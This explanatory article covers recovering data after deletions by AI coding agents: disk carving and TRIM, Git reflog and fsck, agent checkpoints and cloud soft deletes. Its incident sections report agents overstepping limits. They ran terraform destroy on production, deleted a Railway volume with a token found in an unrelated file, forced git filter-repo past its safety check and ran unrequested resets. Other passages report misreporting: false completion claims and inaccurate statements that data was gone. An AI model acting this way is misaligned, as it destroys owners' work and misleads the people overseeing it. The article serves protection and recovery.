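|---|---|---|---|
| NTFS journal | The order of recent changes to file records | File contents, and who made the change | Often only hours, at a typical size of 64 MB |
| ext4 journal | Earlier versions of inodes, including their block lists | File contents, and who made the change | Minutes to hours on a busy disk |
| NTFS change journal | Names, times and kinds of change | File contents, and who made the change | Often days, at a typical size of 32 MB |
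| Master File Table | A deleted file's name, size and clusters | The time of deletion, and the contents of all but tiny files | Until a new file reuses the record |

### Searching the disk by content

When the list of clusters is gone, software can carve files out of the free space, much as researchers did with deleted database rows. For example, a JPEG image starts with the bytes `FF D8 FF` and ends with `FF D9`, so the software searches for the first sequence and copies everything through the second.

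Simple carving assumes that a file's clusters are next to each other. If NTFS stored the first 500 clusters of the photo in one place and the other 268 elsewhere, the carved file would show the top of the mug followed by garbage. Source code and plain text are harder to carve because they have no standard opening bytes.

Carving also loses file names, folders and dates. A shop that recovers 500 product photos this way would have to identify each one by eye, and some might be photos the owner deliberately deleted years ago.

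### TRIM and files full of zeros

All these methods fail if the disk no longer returns the old contents, which is common with solid-state drives (SSDs). An SSD has to erase a large block of memory before it can write there again, so it works faster if the operating system identifies in advance which data it can discard. When NTFS frees the photo's clusters, Windows sends the drive a TRIM command that lists them. Many drives then return zeros for those clusters.

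The Master File Table is still in use, so Windows doesn't trim it. Recovery software can therefore list every deleted file with its correct name and size, but recover only zeros for the contents. The list is still useful for measuring the loss.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a failed recovery at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command to clear a cache, but the folder name came out blank, so the command applied to the whole Linux system and the attached Windows drives. Udaya Kumar P L, the project's director, tried the recovery programs Recuva and EaseUS, which listed the file names but found only zeros in the data. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites.

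The CyberSec Guru, a pseudonymous blogger, writes that the drive physically erased the files within the four minutes the command ran. The zeros don't prove this, because a drive can return zeros as soon as it has processed a TRIM command and physically erase the data later. Even if the data is still on the drive, it can rarely be recovered, because ordinary recovery software can read only what the drive returns.

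Many Linux systems send TRIM commands in a weekly batch instead of after each deletion. The owner of an ext4 disk may therefore have several days to recover files, but should turn off the weekly job immediately.

An agent that doesn't know the type of drive can't reliably predict whether recovery will work. *CRITICAL BUG*, a complaint about Google's Antigravity coding tool, quotes the agent telling a user that the deleted files were "still physically magnetic on your hard drive". That may be true of a hard disk, but an SSD doesn't store data magnetically. The message could give an SSD owner false hope, whereas the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data was gone.

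Hard disks generally offer a much better chance of recovery, as a reply in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a support thread for the AI code editor Cursor, points out. But *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* describes a failed recovery from a 2 TB hard disk. Another Cursor user reports losing more than 30 years of files in June 2026 when the agent cleaned up a desktop folder. The user wrote nothing more to the disk and ran the recovery program R-Studio, including a search by file type. The recovered files had sizes but wouldn't open, and a sample JPEG contained only zeros.

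The search by file type can't have found that JPEG, because a file of zeros lacks the opening bytes it looks for. R-Studio must have located the image from its file record. A reply in the thread suggested that something had overwritten or zeroed the data, which seems inconsistent with the user's statement that nothing wrote to the disk afterwards. The disk may instead have accepted TRIM commands, as do some hard disks that overlap their tracks to fit in more data, but this is a guess because the user didn't give the disk's model.

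### How Gemini CLI lost files by moving them

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The agent had not run any command to delete them. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The agent tried to create the new folder with `mkdir`, didn't detect that the command had failed, and then moved the files to the nonexistent folder.

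On Windows, `move notes.txt archive` puts `notes.txt` inside `archive` if that folder exists. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file to `archive`, and moving another file to the same name can then replace the first one.

The table below shows what directory listings would have contained in an invented example with three files. In the example, the agent meant to create `archive` next to the original folder, `project`.

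| Step | Inside `project` | In the folder above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `notes.txt` (2 KB), `plan.txt` (5 KB), `app.py` (9 KB) | `project` |
| `mkdir` fails | No change | No change |
| Move `notes.txt` | `plan.txt`, `app.py` | `project`, and a 2 KB file called `archive` |
| Move `plan.txt` | `app.py` | `project`, and a 5 KB file called `archive` |
| Move `app.py` | Empty | `project`, and a 9 KB file called `archive` |

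Vanlightly writes that the agent listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete. But the folder would have been empty whether or not the moves had worked. Listing the parent folder after the first move would have revealed the mistake before the agent had lost anything, because `archive` would have appeared with a file size instead of the `<DIR>` that Windows shows for folders.

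Gupta's account fits this sequence. He couldn't find the new folder, and WinBuzzer reports that, in his analysis, each file replaced the previous one until only the last remained. WinBuzzer and Vanlightly both describe the destination as a sub-directory, but it was probably outside the original folder. If it had been inside, the last file would still have been there under its new name, and the agent wouldn't have found the folder empty.

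The agent's confession supports this reading. *Another AI fail*, an online discussion of the case, quotes the agent as writing that it couldn't search outside the project directory and that its commands had "sent your files to an unknown location". The agent was right that `mkdir` had probably failed, but if Gupta's analysis is correct, the location was the name the agent had used in its own commands, and only one file was still there.

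A commenter in the same discussion objected that moving files to a missing folder produces an error and deletes nothing. That is true if one command moves several files. A command that moves a single file can succeed, because moving a file is ordinarily just renaming it, according to GNU's manual for *mv*, the equivalent Linux command. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, describes a separate move for each file.

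The explanation also depends on which program ran the commands. The older Windows Command Prompt can replace an existing file without confirmation when a script runs `move`. PowerShell, its newer alternative, gives an error unless the command forces the replacement, so only the first file would have left the folder. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178* links to what it calls a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation. This doesn't rule out Gupta's explanation, because an agent started from PowerShell can still send its commands to Command Prompt, and the empty folder suggests that this one did.

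Renaming one file over another doesn't write new data over the old contents. NTFS gives the name to the new file and frees the old file's clusters, much as it does in an ordinary deletion. Recovery software might therefore have found some of Gupta's files unless the drive had trimmed them, though WinBuzzer describes the files as permanently deleted. The agent looked for them only in the folder that had never existed.

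The change journal could have confirmed the sequence without relying on the agent. It should have recorded each file's new name, followed by the deletion of the file that previously had that name.

### The loss of 48,000 files through Windows junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the account is harder to check.

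Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, summarises the developer's analysis. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update it in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to other places on the disk.

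If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `project\prices`, deleting everything inside `mirror\prices` empties `project\prices`. A safe script would have removed only the junctions, but the agent's script left them in place and deleted the live files they led to.

The best evidence of the scale is the script's log, which recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

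The total is probably more reliable than the split, because a script that follows junctions may log a live file under its mirror path. Someone reading the log has to work out where each path led. The NTFS change journal could help because each entry identifies the folder that actually held the file. With 20-character names, entries are 104 bytes each, so 55,550 deletions would need about 5.8 MB. A typical 32 MB journal could hold them all, but the developer would need to have copied it before newer entries replaced them.

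The agent's account was more useful here than in the Gemini case. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which held the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the file history unrecoverable, a stronger claim than Antipov makes. Neither source reports that the developer recovered any files. The project analysed historical stock-options data, so many of the files were probably code or tables of numbers, which are difficult to carve even from a hard disk.

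### The Codex deletion of 12 August 2026

Another Windows user lost files between about 21:48 and 21:55 on 12 August 2026 while using OpenAI's Codex coding app. According to the user, whose account is the only public evidence for the incident, a recursive deletion (one that works through every folder inside the chosen one) affected the root of the C: drive, Program Files and other folders outside the project. Windows still started, but many of its functions and installed programs no longer worked.

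The user had Codex's task history but couldn't find the command responsible. The visible task from that day was mainly about a faulty plugin for CorelDRAW, a graphics program. The user did not claim to know the cause, and asked OpenAI to identify the session, the exact command and its working directory, and to say whether anyone had approved the command. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect Codex, but another program running at the same time could have been responsible.

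The change journal could narrow the search if it survived. The first deletions would suggest where the command started, and an investigator could compare their times with Codex's logs. But the journal is on the same drive, and even a damaged Windows installation keeps adding entries, so the user would need to copy it quickly.

The files were unlikely to be recoverable because the drive was a 1 TB SSD with TRIM enabled. The user reported no successful recovery and expected any recovery to be difficult or incomplete. They had, however, avoided formatting the drive, reinstalling Windows or running CHKDSK, a Windows repair tool that can alter file records.

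A Codex user reports in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that they lost 700 GB after asking the agent to delete unnecessary project files. The user repaired the operating system before trying recovery software. A repair can write gigabytes of system files to the drive and overwrite some of the clusters that held the deleted files.

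## Version control: what Git preserves and what it never saw

Most software projects use Git, a version control program, to keep versions of their files. Git stores these versions in a hidden folder called `.git`, so a developer who still has that folder can often recover a deleted file without searching the disk. The developer who lost 48,000 files also lost the Git history in this folder. But Git can restore only what someone has saved in it, and agents often destroy work before anyone has done so.

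### Blobs, trees and commits

Git's history consists mainly of three kinds of object. A blob holds the contents of one file, without its name. A tree works like a folder, matching names to blobs and other trees, as Git's chapter on objects explains. A commit refers to the tree for the whole project and adds a message, author, date and the identity of the previous commit, called its parent. Each commit therefore describes the complete project, and Git works out what changed by comparing it with the parent.

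Git names every object with a hash, a long number calculated from the object's contents. In an example from Stanford University's *Secrets Revealed*, a file containing only the word "sweet" is stored as a blob whose name starts with `aa823728`, whatever the file is called. Changing one letter of the file's contents would produce a new blob with a completely different name.

A new blob name changes the tree that lists it, which changes the commit's hash. The next commit contains that hash, so its hash changes too. CourseDesk's *How Git Actually Works* calls this history "tamper-evident". If an agent alters a price in a commit from March, every later commit on that branch gets a new hash, and anyone who wrote down yesterday's hash can see that the history has changed. Without an earlier hash to compare, the altered history looks normal.

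A file gets into a commit in two steps. `git add` saves the file's current contents as a blob and records that blob in the index, or staging area, which lists the file versions for the next commit. `git commit` then writes the trees and the commit itself.

### Recovering a commit after a hard reset

A branch is a movable label for one commit. Suppose an agent working on the shop's website runs `git reset --hard 9d08e52`, which moves the `main` branch back two commits. Both commits disappear from the branch's history, but their objects are still in `.git`.

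To find them, the owner can use the reflog, a local list of the commits the project has been on. Git adds an entry after each commit, reset or change of branch:

```
$ git reflog
9d08e52 HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to 9d08e52
b71e04d HEAD@{1}: commit: Fix shipping costs
3f2a9c1 HEAD@{2}: commit: Add checkout page
$ git branch rescued b71e04d
```

The last command attaches a new branch to the later of the two commits, which also brings back its parent, the earlier one. If the agent has also deleted the reflog, Git's guide to data recovery recommends `git fsck --full`, which searches for objects that nothing else refers to and would list `b71e04d` as a "dangling commit".

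The owner has some time to recover abandoned commits. Git's garbage collection removes objects that it can't reach from a branch, the index, the reflog or another reference. According to Git's manual, reflog entries for abandoned commits last 30 days by default, and other entries last 90. Automatic collection also waits until the project has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs (files that combine many objects), so a small project may keep abandoned commits for much longer.

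### Recovering a file that was staged but never committed

Suppose the owner writes "sweet" in a new file, `label.txt`, and runs `git add`. The owner then changes the text to "sweet and sour" but doesn't stage the change. An agent runs `git reset --hard`, which removes the file from both the folder and the index. The reflog is no help because there was no commit, but the blob from `git add` still exists:

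```
$ git fsck --lost-found
dangling blob aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d
$ cat .git/lost-found/other/aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d
sweet
```

With the `--lost-found` option, Git copies the contents of each dangling blob into a file. The owner gets "sweet" back, but not "and sour", which Git never stored. The name `label.txt` is also missing, because Git stores file names in trees and no tree listed this blob. In a busy project the command may find hundreds of blobs, and the owner would have to search them for a remembered phrase.

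Staged files have less protection than commits. Once the index no longer refers to a staged file's blob, garbage collection can remove the blob when it is two weeks old. An agent that runs `git gc --prune=now` to free up space would delete it immediately, while a commit still in the reflog would survive.

### Which commands destroy what

Git has no copy of edits that nobody staged or of files it never tracked. The owner has to look for these elsewhere, such as in an editor's history or, as with any deleted file, in the disk's free space. The commands below differ mainly in how much of this work they destroy.

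| Command | What it destroys | What Git may still have |
|---|---|---|
| `git restore prices.csv` | Unstaged edits to that file | The staged version, or the committed one if nobody staged a newer one |
| `git reset --hard` | Staged and unstaged edits to all tracked files, and sometimes untracked files | Commits, and blobs of staged versions |
| `git clean -f` | Untracked files | Nothing |
| `git push --force` | Commits on the remote branch that the pushed version lacks | The same commits in another copy of the project |

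According to Git's manual, `git restore` takes its replacement from the index by default, so staging a file protects the staged version from a plain `git restore`. Staging doesn't protect it from `git reset --hard`, which replaces the index too. Before a reset, Git saves the branch's previous position as `ORIG_HEAD`, which can be used to quickly recover a lost commit but not uncommitted edits.

`git clean` normally refuses to run without `-f`, and its dry run, `-n`, lists the files it would delete. Adding `-x` makes the command also delete ignored files. Developers tell Git to ignore files that are easy to regenerate, but also passwords and local settings, which may exist nowhere else.

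A forced push damages the shared copy on a server but not the agent's own files. If a colleague pushed two commits at 14:00 and the agent force-pushes an older version at 14:30, the branch on the server loses both, though they should still be on the colleague's computer. The safer `--force-with-lease` option blocks the push if the remote branch has changed since the last fetch. However, Git's manual warns that this protection fails if an editor fetches updates in the background, because the local record of the remote branch then matches the server.

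### Agents that discarded uncommitted work in 2026

In the thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user reports that after being asked not to commit certain files, the agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file, discarding several new, uncommitted entries. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed this from a screenshot and called it a known issue. The user couldn't find the entries in Git's history or Cursor's. Running `git fsck` would still have been worthwhile, since an agent preparing a commit may stage a file before deciding to leave it out.

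Changes that seem lost are sometimes in a stash, a set of edits that Git has saved and removed from the working files. Razumovskiy (2026), in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reported losing uncommitted changes to more than 25 files on 28 March, two and a half hours into an agent session. Razumovskiy used timestamped logs to trace the loss to a stash and a reset that nobody had requested. Someone replied in the thread that this appeared to be a bug in Cursor and advised running `git stash pop`, which should restore the changes.

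Advice in another thread, *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, is to check the reflog first, then the stash, `git fsck` and the editor's local history. The reflog is an odd place to start for uncommitted work because it lists only commits, though it would help if the agent had temporarily committed everything and then undone the commit.

An agent can also destroy uncommitted work without running a Git command. According to *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, the agent ran a script that opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied the file, so the script read nothing and saved almost nothing. It damaged about 54 files, reducing many to a single byte. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the script and so didn't show whether the files were intact afterwards. Git's diff against the earlier version showed roughly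 6,000 deleted lines. That count would have left out any lines the user had written but not staged or committed, and restoring the files from Git lost the uncommitted work.

Nobody can calculate from such complaints how often this happens. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counts three independent reports between 25 April and 8 May 2026. In *Claude Code Deleted 92 Images Without Asking*, Boucle describes an agent that ran `git restore` on more than 40 files of uncommitted work, and a scheduled agent whose forced push removed 17 tracked files. Boucle, which identifies itself as an AI agent, was promoting tools that block such commands. The 17 files may have been easier to recover than the uncommitted work, because Git had stored them and an older copy of the project could still contain them.

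### The commit that untracked 876 files

A developer writing as spikelab opened an editor and found that Git was treating almost every file in the project as untracked. The files were still on the disk, but a commit made at 03:33 that morning, `03b2563`, had removed 876 of them from Git with the message "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files". The session that made the commit was about audio transcription, and nobody in it had mentioned deleting anything.

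Ten Claude Code sessions were using the same project and the same index. Claude examined the session transcripts and concluded that the sessions had interfered with one another and left the index missing or damaged. Three automated steps then turned this into a commit:

1. One program ran `git add` whenever Claude edited a file. It found no index, so Git created a new one listing only that file.
2. Another program committed whatever was in the index when a session ended. Because a commit describes the whole project, every file missing from the index counted as deleted.
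3. An AI model wrote the commit message from the list of changes, which made the accident look like routine tidying.

The commit is solid evidence of what was removed from the project's history and when. The collision between sessions is an inference, but a good one, because it explains why the files disappeared from Git but not from the disk. spikelab's figures vary slightly (one passage lists 875 deletions and one modified file), but anyone with the project can get the exact number from the commit.

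spikelab restored everything from the parent commit. That worked, but it carries a risk when the files are still on the disk, because checking out old versions overwrites any newer edits. Restoring only the index, with `git restore --staged --source=03b2563^ .`, would have made Git track the files again without touching their contents. It would have been much worse if an agent had first tried to tidy up with `git clean -fd`, which would have deleted the untracked files themselves.

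spikelab's automation now rebuilds the index if it lists less than half the expected files. It also blocks any automatic commit that deletes more than ten files and has more deletions than additions. spikelab plans to give each session its own working folder and index, using a Git feature called worktrees.

### What a commit proves

A commit's hash identifies the exact contents of every file in the commit and the history that led to it. The hash also covers the author's name and the date, but Git doesn't check whether these are true. An agent using the owner's settings will normally commit under the owner's name, and it can backdate its commits.

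Git's reflog can show when a reset happened without identifying the program that ran it. In March 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code was running a hard reset every ten minutes and destroying uncommitted changes. AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) repeated the claim and cited the regular pattern of resets in the reflog. The developer later found that the resets, which the reflog had timed correctly, came from a tool they had built and left running for testing.

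An agent with write access can also replace the local history. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the developer buildersitch describes asking Claude Code to remove a file from a project's entire history. Claude made a backup branch and ran `git filter-repo`, a program that rewrites history, using `--force` to bypass its safety check. The program rewrote the backup branch too, then ran garbage collection. Only 7 of about 32 commits were left, and buildersitch had never pushed the project to a server. This time Claude accurately reported that commits were missing and that both branches now pointed to the same commit.

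buildersitch recovered most of the files from Claude Code's session logs, which contained the agent's edits and the text of files it had read. A later tool replayed the logged commands to rebuild the Git history as well. In nine trials on three projects whose history was intact, eight runs reproduced the files exactly, and the commit hashes matched if the author and time zone were the same. The method works only for projects that Claude Code created from start to finish. The matching hashes are excellent evidence that the rebuilt history is correct, but they also show that someone can create a commit today that is identical to one from last month.

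The best protection is a copy of the history that the agent can't rewrite. Replit keeps an append-only remote copy, which accepts new commits but rejects attempts to alter or remove old ones. Owners of other Git servers can get much of this protection by setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards`, which rejects forced pushes, and `receive.denyDeletes`, which rejects branch deletions. If no such copy exists, the agent's tool-call log may still contain the hashes of earlier commits, because Git prints a shortened hash after each commit.

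### Coding agents' own file checkpoints

Many coding agents save their own copies of files, partly because users don't commit often enough. Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the `/rewind` command returns files to that point. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains that the system tracks changes made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools.

Rewinding in Claude Code misses changes made by commands, including `rm`, `git restore`, `git clean` and scripts like the one that emptied the 54 files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), normally doesn't cover changes by the user or by other sessions, and skips files that are links to other files. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 latest checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after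 the session last saved one.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, keeps its checkpoints in a separate "shadow" Git repository. The repository tracks only files in the working folder that were modified during the session. Kiro deletes the repository when the session ends, so a user who discovers a mistake should restore or copy the files before closing the session.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each whole-project checkpoint also creates a Git commit, so less work stays uncommitted. A rollback now leaves even the development database unchanged unless the user selects it separately.

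A checkpoint can help even when a command caused the damage. If Claude edited a file with its Edit tool at 14:10 and ran `git restore` on it at 14:30, a checkpoint from 14:20 may contain the uncommitted version. buildersitch used these saved copies during the recovery but found they were incomplete and didn't always include a file's latest version.

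## Copies that cloud providers still hold

Cloud providers often hold copies of disks and databases that an agent can't reach, much as a remote Git server can keep history that an agent has no permission to rewrite. In two incidents in early 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database, and the recent backups disappeared from the company's view too. Both times, the provider restored the data from a copy the company couldn't see.

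### Four meanings of "gone"

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the whole virtual disk through the provider's programming interface (API), and the owner then finds neither the disk nor any backups in the provider's dashboard. The data could be in any of four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | Who can bring the data back |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as deleted | The provider has scheduled the deletion but not carried it out | The owner, until the deadline |
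| Hidden from the customer | The data exists, but the list the owner is looking at leaves it out | The owner, by another route, such as searching the right region |
| Unreachable with the customer's permissions | The data is still in storage, but no request from the owner's account can retrieve it | The provider's staff |
| Physically destroyed | The provider has overwritten the data, or erased the only key to an encrypted copy | Nobody |

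Data can pass through several of these conditions. The provider might mark the shop's disk as deleted on Monday and cut off the owner's access on Wednesday. The contents might stay in storage until another customer's data overwrites them on Friday.

The agent has the owner's permissions or narrower ones, so it gets the same error for data it can't reach as for data that has been destroyed. It is guessing if it reports that the data is permanently gone because a list of backups came back empty, or if it promises that the provider can help.

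### Why a list of backups can be empty

The control plane keeps its own database, with a record for every disk and backup. In the shop's case, the records might look like this:

```
disk     d-71   owner: shop     stored in: blocks 5001-5640
backup   b-12   copy of: d-71   stored in: blocks 8200-8839   taken: 02:00
```

The dashboard lists backups from these records, not from the storage system. When the agent deletes disk d-71, the control plane may also delete every record that refers to it, which is called a cascading delete. If it does, backup b-12 vanishes from the dashboard at once. Its 640 blocks can stay in storage for hours or days, because storage systems commonly reclaim space in the background. Until then, the provider's engineers may be able to create a new record that points to the blocks, but the owner cannot.

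Some copies never appear in the customer's list because the provider makes them for its own use, such as recovering from a fire in a data centre.

A provider's event log is usually separate from its list of current backups. A log entry for a 02:00 backup remains after the backup's own record is gone. The entry is good evidence that the backup once existed, but not that it still does.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

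On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production systems behind DataTalks.Club's online courses. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The platform's operator, alexeyondata, gives the fullest account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

The platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS). alexeyondata managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a description in code. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as new. The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists.

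The deletion took four steps:

1. alexeyondata had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. At about 10 p.m., Claude used Terraform to deploy a new website from the same setup as the course platform. With no state file, Terraform started building a second copy of everything.
2. alexeyondata noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
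3. Meanwhile, alexeyondata copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one.
4. Claude then wrote that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually, and ran it at about 11 p.m.

Claude's reasoning would have been sound if it had used that evening's state file, which listed the duplicates. The old file listed the production systems, so the command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers. alexeyondata had read Claude's explanation and let the command run. Claude had advised against combining the two projects, but alexeyondata wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.

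When alexeyondata asked where the database was, Claude reported the deletion accurately. It was less clear whether any backup had survived. AWS made one every night at 2 a.m., but its console, the web page where customers manage their resources, now listed none. AWS's database service deletes automatic backups along with a database unless the deletion request includes an option to keep them.

The service's event log listed a backup from 2 a.m., but nothing opened when alexeyondata clicked on it. The console did not show whether the backup was hidden, unreachable or destroyed.

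At about midnight, alexeyondata paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. Support staff replied within 40 minutes and confirmed that the request was to delete everything, including the snapshots. But they also found a snapshot that wasn't visible in alexeyondata's console. The data still existed, but alexeyondata didn't have permission to access it. The support engineer couldn't restore it either and had to pass the case to an internal team.

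About 24 hours after the deletion, the snapshot appeared in the console and alexeyondata rebuilt the database from it. The restored `courses_answer` table had 1,943,200 rows, so it wasn't empty or badly damaged, but alexeyondata gives no count from before the deletion. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it was 21 hours old when Claude ran the command. Any homework students submitted that Thursday would then be missing, though alexeyondata doesn't mention any missing work.

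alexeyondata has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so `terraform destroy` can't remove them. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. Saving such counts for every table would provide the baseline that was missing in February.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database. The agent had been working in staging, a separate environment for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is what the hosting company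 Railway calls a virtual disk.

The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent then sent Railway's API this request:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held production data, but the request identified it only by a number. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

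When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked the volume's number nor read Railway's documentation. "I guessed instead of verifying," it wrote. Futurism points out that Crane's account of the cause relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. The deletion request itself is better evidence, and Railway has confirmed it. The agent also called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but the deletion turned out to be reversible.

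Crane had good reasons to believe it at the time. The recent backups were no longer available, and Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The current version of that page, *Backups*, still has the warning. It also describes the backups as copy-on-write, so Crane's complaint that they are too close to the original is fair. But the warning covers only backups that customers manage, and Railway had other copies.

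The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined in the past three months were still paying PocketOS but no longer had accounts in its database.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane suspected that it wasn't, or that Railway had no recovery method and was trying to build one. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had just said the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

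Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" of customers' data, even for customers who have not set up backups, according to Railway employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request also triggered a cascading delete that made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Abdelwahab implies that Railway restored the off-site copy, but the customer's backups may have survived in storage too.

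Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. That is probably close to the truth, but neither side has published a count, and Crane's message came too soon after the news for a thorough check. PocketOS's customers had been working in the three-month-old database since the weekend, so the company also had to merge Friday's data with whatever they had entered.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, still gives the first version of the story, reporting the loss of all backups and "significant data loss".

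### What a 48-hour soft delete covers

A soft delete marks data as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a set period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Afterward, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API and also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups.

If this rule had applied in April, Crane could have undone the deletion in moments without waiting for Railway's staff. But if an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until Monday morning, the 48-hour period will already have ended.

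Recovery also depends on which operation the agent chose. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer reported accidentally replacing a database volume on 7 May. According to the reply, deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period, and Railway emails the customer a link to restore it. Wiping a volume, which empties it but keeps it in place, has no such protection.

### A schema dropped by SQL

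In May 2026, another Railway customer asked for the kind of help PocketOS had received. The customer ran bookings and finances for a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada. At 8:45 one morning, a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command had destroyed the main schema (a named group of tables) in its PostgreSQL database, along with everything in it. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad) doesn't identify who or what ran the command, so an agent may not have been involved.

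docrocket-mad had no backups in the dashboard and cited Abdelwahab's post about disaster backups. The answer pinned as the thread's solution was that the two cases were different. At PocketOS, the agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API. Here the volume was intact and working normally, and the database had carried out a valid command. The answer added that Railway couldn't roll back individual queries unless the customer had made backups.

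This explains why a soft delete wouldn't have helped. The control plane never received a request to delete anything, so it had no deletion to postpone. This reason doesn't explain as well why Railway didn't use a disaster backup, because an off-site copy from the previous night would contain the tables however they were later destroyed. Railway may not have had such a copy. If its off-site copies follow the live volume continuously, they would have copied the damage within minutes. Or Railway may reserve these copies for its own failures and for deletions through its own systems. It's unclear from the answer in the thread which is true.

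docrocket-mad had at least copied the database's files before restarting anything, and turned to decoding the write-ahead log, which can contain new rows and images of recently changed pages. Bookings from that week had a better chance than the details of a customer whose page in the table hadn't changed for months. docrocket-mad closed the thread while the recovery was still under way.

Point-in-time recovery is the right tool for this kind of loss, if the customer turned it on beforehand. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) describes a command for it and uses a restore to 30 minutes ago as the example. docrocket-mad wrote to Railway 20 minutes after the drop, so a restore to 30 minutes before that message would have brought back every table.

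### Losses wrongly blamed on an agent

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit was gone. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole project (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown.

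TV4 then investigated and found human error, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 has an interest in how the incident looks, and neither side has published a log. Still, a named executive's account of an investigation's findings is better evidence than unnamed sources in a first-day report.

The accounts agree that the backup system had failed and that the raw footage survived. Nobody has reported a hidden copy of the edit. The programme's makers could cut the season again from the footage, but this pushed the premiere into 2027. Editing programs usually store the list of cuts in a project file that is tiny compared with the footage, so a separate copy of that file might have saved most of the work.

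A Railway customer also blamed an agent too soon, reporting that it had replaced a data volume with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026). Railway found all 433 MiB of the data still on the volume. The database's write-ahead log was corrupt after a service disruption on 19 May, and the customer had been offline for a week. Replacing or wiping the "empty" volume would have lost data that was still recoverable.

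### Which deletions a provider can reverse

These cases suggest that a provider's chances of recovering data depend mostly on where the deletion took place:

| What happened | Can the provider usually reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted a disk or database through the provider's API or dashboard | Often, for hours or days, because of a soft delete, data still in storage or the provider's own copies |
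| Someone wiped a disk but kept it | Much less often, and the wipe may remove the backups too |
| Someone deleted tables, rows or files on a working disk | Usually only from backups or point-in-time recovery that the customer had turned on |
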